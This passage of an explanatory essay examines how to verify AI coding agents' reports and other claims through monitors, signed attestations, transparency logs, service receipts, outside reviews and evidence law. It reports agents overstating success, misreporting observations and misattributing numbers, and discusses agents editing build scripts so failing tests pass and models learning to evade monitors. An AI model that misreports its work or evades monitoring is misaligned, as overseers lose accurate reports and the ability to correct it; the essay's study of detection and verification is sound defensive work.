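| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
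| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent credited a new release with an older release's health check |

Overstated success is by far the most common, and it often accompanies real work. In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Even if a harness had recorded the test results correctly, a reader would have been wrong to think the work had reached its destination.

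An agent can misreport an observation at the first step, when it writes up what its tools returned. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and kept only the output line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the line meant only that the check had run and changed nothing. Later validation found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside reported problems. If the agent had quoted the line, an attentive reader could have seen that it didn't support "All clean".

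Misattributed evidence is harder to catch because the evidence is genuine but belongs to something else. After pushing a fix, one agent reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was for an older version of the code. The old process was still running and the new build had not started. In the login example, the equivalent is a test run from before the agent's last edit. A monitor that checks only whether the log contains a passing result will accept that run. It must also check that the result and the claim refer to the same version of the code.

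Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its input is a complete report and the records that precede it, but not the user's later reaction. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the records, guided by the four categories, then returns a judgment with supporting evidence for each claim. The baseline was the same model with the same material and a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

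The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published precision and recall imply that 484 of these claims, about one in five, were unfaithful, and they give the following counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Plain request | 289 | 78 |

That is a large improvement for what seems to be mostly better instructions, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the categories. Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one, an agent claimed that an installation command had generated a file that the command normally generates, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file was there. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and that training agents against an imperfect detector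 could teach them to evade it.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Misattribution may be a bigger problem where reports contain many numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined a public benchmark in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems and wrote up the results as papers. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity, and commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

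Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Removing settings and extraction errors left 211 reported results, and 53 of these had no proper support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. When the sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in these papers, such cases make up 81% of the unsupported results. One paper credited the proposed method with a score that came from the baseline it was meant to beat. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The other six unsupported numbers were not in the files, but the agent may have computed them without saving them rather than invented them.

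So searching an agent's files for a reported number is a poor check: it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also asks whether the number belongs to the result described. It finds every stored value that rounds to the reported one and scores how well the surrounding words agree,

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}},$$

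where $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ is the set of words in the stored value's label and location. Shared words raise the score, and long generic labels lower it.

One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, and this match scored 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify it. To guard against coincidence, the program also scores ten slightly altered numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them.

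Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. However, it certified only about 23% of the reported results in a held-out sample, and an estimated 57% of the numbers it declined to certify in that sample were also traceable. Because an unverified claim may still be true, a monitor that cannot confirm a relayed claim should record it as unconfirmed. Recording a true claim as false would add a new error to the chain.

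Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, erred in the other direction. It accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The two methods work well together. On the results that nobody had used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

### Is it worth checking every report?

One reasonable objection is that verifying every report wastes time because most are accurate. The SWE-chat sample partly supports this, since nearly 63% of reports had no identified unfaithful claim and about four in five claims were faithful.

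Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a lower error rate in *AgentSWE*. They had five models build or improve software agents on request in the Codex harness: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Six of 42 final reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 on optimised ones, about 15% overall, conflicted with the builders' own records. All nine claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records.

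Anthropic found a far lower rate still in its internal monitoring of Opus 5, where less than 0.01% of monitored completions contained answers that seriously misrepresented the computation behind them.

These numbers measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers all monitored completions, many of which presumably gave the model little to misreport, and counts only cases that an automated monitor caught and that reached a certain severity. OverclaimBench's 80.4% covers only long reviews that the agent had failed to finish, so both figures could be accurate for the same model. The *AgentSWE* figure counts only contradictions with the builder's own records. The agents it built often failed on cases the builder had never seen, so a report could be consistent with everything the builder knew and still give readers far too good an impression of the agent.

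Better models may reduce the problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This improvement may not extend to subagents' claims. The result comes from an automated audit, and Mythos 5's review had criticised the Opus 5 version of that audit for limited coverage of multi-agent settings. Progress has been uneven. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing false claims in its earlier model o3 by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

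The objection is strongest against checking everything by hand and to the same depth. Not checking usually causes only modest extra work when someone notices the error. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time. Errors that nobody notices are likely to do more harm, because the next developer or agent reads the report rather than retracing the work. Yang and colleagues recommend routine checks whose depth depends on the decision at stake. That seems right, and the *AgentSWE* results suggest concentrating on claims of success.

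For the login repair, this means checking "tests passed" against the harness's log before the code goes live. A wrong count of edited files can be corrected later. If nobody has time to check the log, the dashboard can still display "agent reported: tests passed" with a link to the original message, so the employee who later writes the incident file can find the source.

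## Attested claims: what other parties sign

A monitor that cannot see the test process can request a signed statement from a party with its own access to the tests, such as the build service, instead of relying on the agent's account. However many dashboards and incident files the statement passes through, the last reader can still check it against the service's key. This is an improvement on a relayed claim, but people tend to infer more from a signature than it supports.

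### What a signature settles

Suppose the build service signs the statement "all tests passed on version 7c1e". A reader may draw four conclusions from it, and each needs its own support:

| Conclusion | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The build service signed the statement | A valid signature, and a reliable directory that assigns the key to the service |
| Nobody has changed the text since | A valid signature |
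| The service had access to the tests | Knowledge of how the service works, for example that it runs tests on its own machines |
| The tests passed | The service's access, care and honesty, or a look at the test output |

A successful signature check supports only the first two. The check would still succeed if the service had tested the wrong version, or if a bug made it report every test suite as passing.

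What a signer had access to also doesn't determine whether its statement is true. A service can misreport tests it ran itself or sign a correct statement about tests it never ran. Much recent work on attestation is meant to show readers what the signer had access to.

### A signed account of the agent's machine

Some attestations concern the machine that runs an agent rather than the agent's work. RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, sets out how a machine can convince a distant party that it is running particular software. Suppose the company's code repository accepts the agent's changes only from machines that run an approved version of the harness. The check involves four main roles:

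- The *attester* is the agent's machine. A protected component, often a security chip, hashes the harness and other software as they load, then signs the hashes.
- The *endorser* is usually the chip's manufacturer. It vouches that the chip holding this key is genuine and describes what the chip can do.
- The *verifier* checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of approved software and applies the company's policy.
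- The *relying party* is the code repository, which uses the verifier's conclusion to accept or refuse a change.

The machine sends *evidence*, which consists of observed claims by the chip, such as "the harness file has hash 9f3c". From this the verifier infers an *attestation result*, such as "this machine runs an approved harness". The result is still an inferred claim, even though it is signed. A verifier with an outdated list of approved versions can reach a wrong result from accurate evidence. If the repository keeps only the result, nobody can repeat the comparison later.

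Evidence can also be stale. After someone has tampered with the harness, the machine could resend hashes from before the tampering, so a verifier normally supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, applies these roles to agents. In its design, the record of an action can include evidence, an attestation result or a pointer to either, so that an auditor can establish what was running, and in what configuration, when the agent acted. The record can also show that no evidence was available, since that may matter to the auditor.

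For the login repair, suppose the approved harness always fills its exit-status field from the test process, never from the model's prose. Anyone who can read the harness's code can confirm this, and the attestation gives them reason to believe that the same code wrote the log. They can then treat the exit status as an observed claim, even if they have never had access to the machine.

The hashes identify the code but don't show what it did with its inputs. An approved harness that copies "tests passed" from the agent's closing message will still do so on a machine with flawless evidence. Hashes that the chip took at start-up also can't show a break-in an hour later. The model usually runs on another company's computers, so the harness's hash doesn't identify the model or explain its choices. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture cannot solve model alignment.

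In one of the draft's examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Every machine in the chain may have been running approved software, but to find out who changed the order, the user needs to know what each agent asked the next one to do. The draft therefore adds delegation records, which the agents write, and service records, in which each service describes the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it.

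The word "attestation" can mislead here, because Kühlewind and Birkholz use it for a range of assurances that starts with self-assertion. In their vocabulary, an agent that signs its own record has attested to it, even though no outside party has vouched for anything. They do not treat this as equal to attestation by an outside party, and write that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot by itself give a third party a record that the agent is unable to deny later.

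### Who filled in each field of a build statement

SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, defines a standard format for build provenance, which is a statement of how a build platform turned source code into software. The platform signs the whole statement, but some of the content comes from other sources. SLSA distinguishes the platform's control software from the platform's users, who choose what to build and supply the steps that run.

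| Field | What it contains | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `builder.id` | The platform that ran the build | The platform |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | The platform |
| `externalParameters` | The source repository, settings and other choices open to the user | The user chooses, and the platform records the choices |
| `internalParameters` | Settings under the platform's control | The platform |
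| `resolvedDependencies` | Source code and components that the build fetched | The platform or, at Level 2, possibly the user's build |
| `subject` | Names and hashes of the files produced | The platform or the user's build |

How much a reader can rely on these fields depends on the build level. At Level 1, the provenance may be incomplete or unsigned. At Level 2, a hosted platform must generate and sign it, with exceptions for the names and hashes of the output files and for fields that the level does not require. At Level 3, the platform must keep its signing key out of reach of the user's build steps and must generate or verify every field, apart from the exceptions carried over from Level 2. The external parameters must also be complete, so that a user cannot influence the build in unrecorded ways. Even at Level 3, the list of dependencies is only a best effort.

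The exception for output files is understandable, because the build steps are the best source for a list of the files they produced. But a build step could download a finished program from elsewhere and list it as an output. Even with an accurate hash and a valid signature, the reader would learn little about how that program was made. So one signature can cover the platform's observations, a user's choices and claims that the platform accepted from the user's build.

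None of the fields holds a test result. If the external parameters point to a build script that runs the test suite and stops when a test fails, a reader can reasonably infer from the built file that the tests passed. But a coding agent can usually edit the build script, which tends to sit in the same repository as the login page. An agent that edited the script to continue after a failure would get equally valid provenance. The reader therefore has to open the script at the exact version named in the provenance and check whether the agent changed it.

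A separate signed test result, such as the in-toto type with fields for passed and failed tests, makes the inference unnecessary but doesn't show where the result came from. Test programs normally run among the user's build steps. If those steps also write the result and the platform only signs it, the agent's own code may have written the signed result.

### What registration in a transparency log adds

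Someone can delete a signed statement that makes them look bad. For example, if the build service signs "two tests failed" on Monday and "all tests passed" on Tuesday, they can delete Monday's statement and hand over only Tuesday's. Transparency logs make this harder.

In the architecture of SCITT, the IETF working group on supply-chain transparency, a party that has signed a statement submits it to a transparency service. The service checks who issued the statement, applies its rules for admission, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a proof of registration. (SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it concerns a log entry, not an agent's action.)

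Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row covers two hashes below it. With four entries whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the hash at the top, called the root, is

$$R = H(H(h_1, h_2), H(h_3, h_4)).$$

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the service supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. The reader hashes the entry, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with $H(h_1, h_2)$ and compares the outcome with the published root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Independent witnesses can sign the root, which makes it hard for the log's operator to show different histories to different readers.

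According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, attestation concerns whether a record is authentic, and transparency concerns whether it existed as claimed. Once a statement is registered, nobody can credibly deny that it existed at that time with that content, but the content may still be false. If a harness registers a false "tests passed", the registration proves that the harness had made this claim by then, but not when the tests ran. The main value of registration against a dishonest issuer is that the issuer cannot quietly withdraw a statement after other evidence contradicts it.

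A proof of inclusion also does not show that a reader has received every matching entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a log operator that returns ten entries when twenty match the query. All ten pass every check, and the reader has no sign that the others exist. Entries can be missed without malice if the log's search index does not cover them or the reader queries the wrong log. Rekor, a widely used log for signed software, does not index every field a reader might want to search by.

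To close this gap, the log's operator can sign a statement that an answer is complete up to a given log size, which at least makes the operator accountable for an omission. Readers can also download the whole log and search it themselves, though this takes considerable resources. Or issuers can submit to several independent logs, so that hiding an entry would require all the operators to cooperate. None of these methods recovers a statement that nobody submitted.

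### Receipts from the service that received the call

The caller and the outside service are best placed to describe a call between them, but only the service is independent of the agent. Figuera's Sello protocol builds on this observation. It assumes that an adversary controls both the agent and its operator, the company that runs the agent's software, and that the agent's owner, on whose behalf it acts, still wants a trustworthy account.

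Suppose the coding agent pushes its login repair to a code-hosting service that supports Sello. The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token, a signed permission to use the service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key. Because the token's issuer has signed it, the agent cannot replace the owner's key with another one.
2. The service verifies the token and then carries out or refuses the push.
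3. The service writes a receipt. It contains an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, a status ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
4. The service encrypts the receipt to the owner's key, signs the encrypted version with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. Later, the owner computes a hash of the token and asks the log for receipts labelled with that hash. For each one, the owner checks the proof of inclusion, looks up the service's public key, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

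The design combines four properties: the receiving service signs the receipts, only the owner can read their contents, a public log holds them, and the owner can find them without the operator's help. Figuera argues that these properties depend on one another. Without encryption, receipts on a public log would expose private business. If the receipts were encrypted but the log were private, the owner would have to trust whoever runs it. A public log is of little use to an owner who cannot find their receipts in it.

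The cryptography takes little processor time or space. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and checking one took about 0.28, and the signed envelope is 467 bytes whatever the size of the action. These measurements used a simulated log, so they exclude the network delay of a real one, but a service can submit receipts in the background after it has answered the agent.

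Sello assumes that the adversary has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key, and that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. It also depends on the token's issuer, which Figuera does not list as an assumption. An adversary with the issuer's signing key could create a token containing its own encryption key. The receipts would then go to the adversary, under a label the owner would not know to search for. If the operator issues the tokens, as seems natural for a hosted agent, the protection against a dishonest operator is much weaker than the paper suggests.

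The protocol does address the theft of a service's key. A thief can put any date on a forged receipt, including one before the theft, so when the service revokes the key, owners ignore the receipt's date and use the time the log added it. They reject any receipt the log added after the revocation, but forgeries added between the theft and the revocation still pass.

#### Calls that leave no receipt

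A receipt exists only if the agent calls a service that issues one, so an agent that works entirely through other channels leaves the same empty log as an agent that does nothing. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and describes it as the protocol's most fundamental limitation. Even without an attack, much of a coding agent's work leaves no receipts. In the login example, the hosting service would sign for the push, but no outside party takes part in editing the file or running the tests locally, so those steps would leave no receipts.

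As a possible remedy, designated services could issue signed heartbeats throughout a session, so that a missing one would be a warning. Ganesan's authenticator uses heartbeats for a similar purpose. However, the operator could block the services' heartbeats, and Sello's first version does not include them.

Readers can easily read too much into a receipt. If the agent asks a build service to run the tests and three of them fail, the service may well record "success" because it handled the request properly. The failures are in the output, and the receipt contains only a hash of that output. The owner has to get the output from somewhere else, and can then use the hash to confirm that it is genuine.

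Services may also collude with the operator, and a single false receipt from a real service passes every check. Figuera suggests looking for corroboration, because a real action that involved several services should leave receipts from all of them. That helps with a travel booking, where an airline, a bank and a hotel might each sign, but not with a push to a single code host. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge the same weakness in their own architecture, which does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened or operators who collude across all the roles.

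The most practical obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and names three things that might change this: a legal mandate, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, or customers who will pay more for services that issue them. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but requiring receipts from the services an agent calls would be a further step.

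#### Who holds the key in other receipt systems

Several other projects offer signed receipts for agent actions, but most are less independent than the word "receipt" suggests. According to Figuera's survey, the agent's own platform signs the receipts in Agent Receipts, which its maintainer compares to C2PA's signed labels for media files. The agent itself signs in the Agent Passport System, and a gateway under the operator's control signs in Pipelock and AgentROA. All of these can protect a record against later editing, but no party outside the operator's control vouches for the action.

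The survey comes from the designer of a competing protocol, and only Sello scores "yes" on all four properties. Signet's "no" for receiver-side signing is debatable, because Figuera describes a version in which the tool server signs its responses with its own key. Whether that counts presumably depends on who runs the server. A signature from the operator's own server adds little independence, but if an outside company runs the server, Signet already has the property that matters most.

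### Two signatures on the same receipt

XAIP receipts avoid the adoption problem because they don't need the service's cooperation. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) specifies a format in which the agent that used a tool signs a record of the call. The party that delegated the work, which the draft calls the caller, can also sign it. Like the other drafts, this one is an individual submission and not a standard.

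In the login example, the main agent could be the caller and the subagent that ran the tests the signing agent. The subagent records the tool's name, hashes of the task and the result, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and when it finished. It signs this record and sends the text to the main agent, which signs it too and returns the signature without sharing its key. A reader then has two valid signatures on one account of the tests, which looks like corroboration.

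In xkumakichi's draft, the caller's signature means that the caller accepts the record as an account of work it delegated. It does not imply that the caller observed the result or checked the success, timing and failure fields. The main agent, for example, can recompute the hash of the task it delegated and compare it with the one in the record, but it did not see the tests run and may not have received their output. A caller that signs whatever it receives "adds attribution but no verification". The draft recommends that callers at least confirm that the record names them and matches a task they assigned.

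The success field is true if the call met "the agent's success criterion". If a subagent's criterion is that the test command ran to the end, it could report success with half the tests failing, and both signatures would be valid. The signed record also identifies the tool only by name, so a reader cannot tell which version of `run_tests` was called, and one version might skip the slow tests.

Two signatures count as two sources only if different parties control the keys. xkumakichi warns that a caller and an agent that share a process, an operator or a key-management system are not two independent observers. A main agent and its subagent will often share all three. The format also allows the caller and the agent to be the same identity when there was no delegation. Even an independent caller and agent can collude to sign a record of a call that never took place.

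The draft's summary originally stated that a co-signature prevents one party from fabricating a receipt. A June 2026 revision replaced this with the narrower claim that two signatures bind both parties to the same record. A missing co-signature is still a reason for suspicion, because a subagent that invents a task cannot get an honest caller's signature for it. If both parties have signed, neither can credibly claim in a later dispute to have accepted a different version.

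The main tradeoff between the two designs is the signer's access to the request versus ease of adoption. A Sello receipt comes from a party that handled the request, but most services will not issue one. An operator can start producing XAIP receipts right away, but a reader has to find out separately what each signer could observe.

### A reviewer who has only the company's papers

The hardest cases involve an outside party that is identifiable, competent and honest but has seen only what the party under review supplied. Reviews of AI companies' safety claims are a clear example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. METR's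 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more information.

| | Misalignment review (October) | Automated R&D review (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact non-public information |
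| What METR disclosed | Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback changed no conclusions | All redactions that mattered to the conclusions |

The October review is an attested claim because named people outside the company vouch for it. They attest to their judgment of a report. They observed its text and reasoning, so they can confirm that an argument holds together or has a gap. Anything the report contains about what models did inside the company is a relayed claim for them, and signing the review does not make it an observation. Financial auditors ask a bank directly for a client's balance for much the same reason, since a client can forge the confirmation. Jurkovic and colleagues state these limits at the top of the review and describe it as relatively lightweight. The risk is that a later summary shortens all this to "METR reviewed the company's misalignment risks".

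In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews dealt with different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether access to additional data led to this partial disagreement.

Evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. The public would then rely on the evaluator's word about material that nobody else can check, so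 it is important for evaluators to separate what they measured from what the company told them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, combines METR's own tests of models, information from the participating companies and published literature. To weigh one of its findings, a reader has to know which of these it came from.

#### A record of misbehaviour that may be too short

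When a company records incidents in which its internal agents misbehave, the record contains only the incidents that someone noticed, and the company may have used those incidents to train the next model. Neither signatures nor complete access to the company's files would solve this problem, even if every entry is accurate and a hash chain shows that nobody has removed any.

In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents, along with whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. Separately, it would analyse whether the developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

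A simple calculation shows why the two belong together. If agents misbehave $N$ times and the monitors catch a share $d$ of the cases, the record contains

$$R = N \times d$$

incidents. Suppose a company's record falls from 60 incidents to 20 after a round of training. If the monitors still catch 60% of cases, misbehaviour has dropped from 100 cases to about 33. If the training instead taught the model to avoid what the monitors look for, there may still be 100 cases, of which the monitors now catch 20%. The record is the same in both situations. Yang and colleagues gave a similar warning about training agents against a detector of false work reports.

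To tell the situations apart, a reviewer needs an estimate of $d$ that does not come from the incident record. One way to get it is to stage misbehaviour and count how often the monitors react. METR has red-teamed (tried to defeat) the internal agent monitoring of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such tests can reveal blind spots, but the resulting rate applies only to the attacks the testers thought of. A model that has learned from training which behaviour attracts attention may misbehave in other ways.

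Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on outside attesters at this stage. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. On this view, talk of auditing is premature because an auditor has nothing definite to sign. The objection fits a claim such as "our models are safe enough", but it applies less to narrow claims. An evaluator with access to the files could already sign a statement that the company recorded 20 incidents between two dates, provided the statement also includes the monitors' measured detection rate or a note that nobody has measured it.

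## How courts treat witnessed facts, repeated statements and certified records

Courts distinguished witnessed, repeated and certified claims long before anyone kept logs of AI agents. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, determine what evidence a judge or jury may consider. The committees that drafted the rules and their amendments also published notes explaining their reasons.

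Suppose a customer who lost money in the break-in sues the company that released the login repair. The company wants to prove that the code passed its tests before release. It can offer employees' testimony, the agent's log and a certificate from the build service.

### Personal knowledge and hearsay

Under Rule 602, a witness may testify about a matter only if a jury could reasonably find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. An engineer who watched the test run can testify about what appeared on the screen. The drafters based the rule on the common law's insistence on the most reliable source of information, which for an event that people can see or hear is someone who saw or heard it.

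An engineer who only read the agent's closing message has personal knowledge of the message but not of the tests. The drafters explain in their note on the rule that a witness may know first-hand that someone made a statement, but can't testify on that basis to the facts it describes. The same distinction in a log separates "agent reported that tests passed" from "tests passed".

Even a witness who heard a statement directly usually can't repeat it in court as proof of what it asserts. That would be hearsay, the term Dai and colleagues borrowed to name their benchmark. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces Rule 801, which defines hearsay as a statement that a person does not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". The U.S. Code's *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2011) makes hearsay inadmissible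 unless a federal statute, the evidence rules or another Supreme Court rule provides otherwise.

The drafters distrust hearsay because a jury can't easily judge the perception, memory and sincerity of someone who isn't in court. A witness in court takes an oath, testifies in front of the jury and faces cross-examination. If a human tester said in the corridor that the tests had passed, and the engineer repeats this in court, nobody can ask the tester which tests they ran. The usual remedy is to call the tester as a witness.

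Whether a statement is hearsay also depends on why a party offers it. If the company offers the tester's remark only to show that it had reason to think the code was safe, the remark is not hearsay, because it could have influenced the company's decision whether or not it was true.

### Business records and the statements inside them

The most important hearsay exception for logs is Rule 803(6), on business records, which grew out of a common-law rule about shopkeepers' account books. According to the treatise section *§ 33.10 Business Records*, someone must have made the record at or near the time of the event, from first-hand knowledge or from information passed on by a person with such knowledge. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and make such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness or a certificate must establish these facts.

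The drafters trust these records because businesses check and depend on them, routine makes people precise, and employees have a duty to be accurate. Courts still exclude a record that meets the conditions if the opponent shows that its source or the circumstances of its preparation "indicate a lack of trustworthiness", in the wording reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. The 2013 text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 803* did not specify which side had to show this.

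Courts put less trust in records that a business makes with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered a statement that its train driver had given after a collision. The Supreme Court refused to treat it as a business record because such reports were mainly useful for litigation rather than for running trains. The company's incident file, which an employee opened only after the break-in, may have the same problem.

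Under Rule 803(7), if a business regularly records a certain kind of event, a party may offer the absence of an entry as evidence that the event did not happen. A missing approval entry for the login repair would therefore be evidence that nobody approved it only if the company regularly recorded approvals. This is close to Brömme's distinction between "Unobserved" and "Unknown".

A reliable record can contain an unreliable statement. The drafters give the example of a police report that includes a bystander's story. The officer had a duty to write the report, but the bystander had no such duty, so copying the story accurately into the report does not make it more reliable. Under Rule 805, when one hearsay statement contains another, each needs its own exception, and the same applies to any number of layers.

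Suppose a human tester had reported the result to a release manager, who entered it in the release record, and an employee later copied it into the incident file. A court would consider the report, the entry and the incident file separately. The report and the entry probably qualify as business records, since the tester and the manager made them as part of their regular jobs. The incident file may not, so the company would do better to offer the release record itself.

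### Authentication by witness or certificate

The company must also show that the file it offers is the log of this run. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the file is what the company says it is. A witness with knowledge of the file can provide this evidence. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) also allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result.

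That wording conflates whether the output came from the system with whether it is right. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism. It reports that a 2025 memo to the rules' advisory committee warned that repealing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine output.

Since 2017, parties have been able to use a certificate instead of an authenticating witness for some electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that a method of digital identification, normally a comparison of hashes, confirms the copy. The drafters made the change because parties were paying witnesses to come to court and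 confirm things that the other side often did not dispute.

Such a certificate is an attested claim about a narrow subject. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) points out that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. A certificate may persuade a court that the log came from the harness, but the customer can still argue that the harness copied "tests passed" from the agent's message.

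### Chain of custody

A witness can often identify a gun by its serial number, but one bag of white powder looks much like another. To show that the powder in court is the powder from the arrest, prosecutors establish a chain of custody, which is an account of the people who held it.

An officer who seizes a powder as evidence seals it in a bag and writes the date, a case number and their initials on the seal. An evidence clerk logs the time and the shelf where the bag is stored. A courier signs for the bag and takes it to the laboratory, where an analyst checks that the seal is unbroken and that the number matches the paperwork, then opens the bag, takes a sample and reseals it. The bag goes back to the evidence room, and at trial a witness identifies the seals. If the documents leave a gap, such as a weekend in the officer's car, someone could have swapped or contaminated the powder then.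 In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that such gaps normally affect the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility.

For digital evidence, hashes do much of the work of the seals. If the company decides to preserve the disk of the machine on which the coding agent ran, the procedure is roughly this:

1. An examiner records the disk's serial number, who had access to the machine and when someone shut it down.
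2. The examiner connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that allows reading but prevents changes.
3. Software copies every sector of the disk into an image file and computes a hash of the disk's contents and of the image. Matching hashes show that the copy is exact.
4. The examiner writes the hash in signed notes and locks the original disk away.
5. Each analyst who later receives a copy hashes it and compares the result with the notes.
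6. A qualified person certifies the match under Rule 902(14).

Once the examiner records the hash, it matters much less who handles the copies, because any change to a copy would be detectable. But the hash can't show what happened before step 3. If an administrator edited the log on the evening of the break-in and the examiner arrived the next morning, every later check would only confirm that the copy matches the edited log.

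A complete chain of custody shows that an item is the same one that was collected and, for a disk image, that its contents have not changed since it was first hashed. It does not show that the contents are true. For the powder, it shows that the laboratory tested what the officer seized, but not that the test was accurate. For the disk, it shows only that the words "tests passed" were on it when the examiner copied it.

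Custody may matter more as fabricated evidence improves. The advisory committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for items, including text, that an opponent claims were fabricated with generative AI. The opponent would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than Rule 901(a) sets. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee's reporter has proposed a list of facts that could support such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps and gaps in custody. So far the problem seems rare in federal courts. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, 15 reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

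### Three cases about laboratory results

In criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment also gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose is to serve as evidence in a prosecution. Laboratory reports are hard to classify because they look like neutral measurements.

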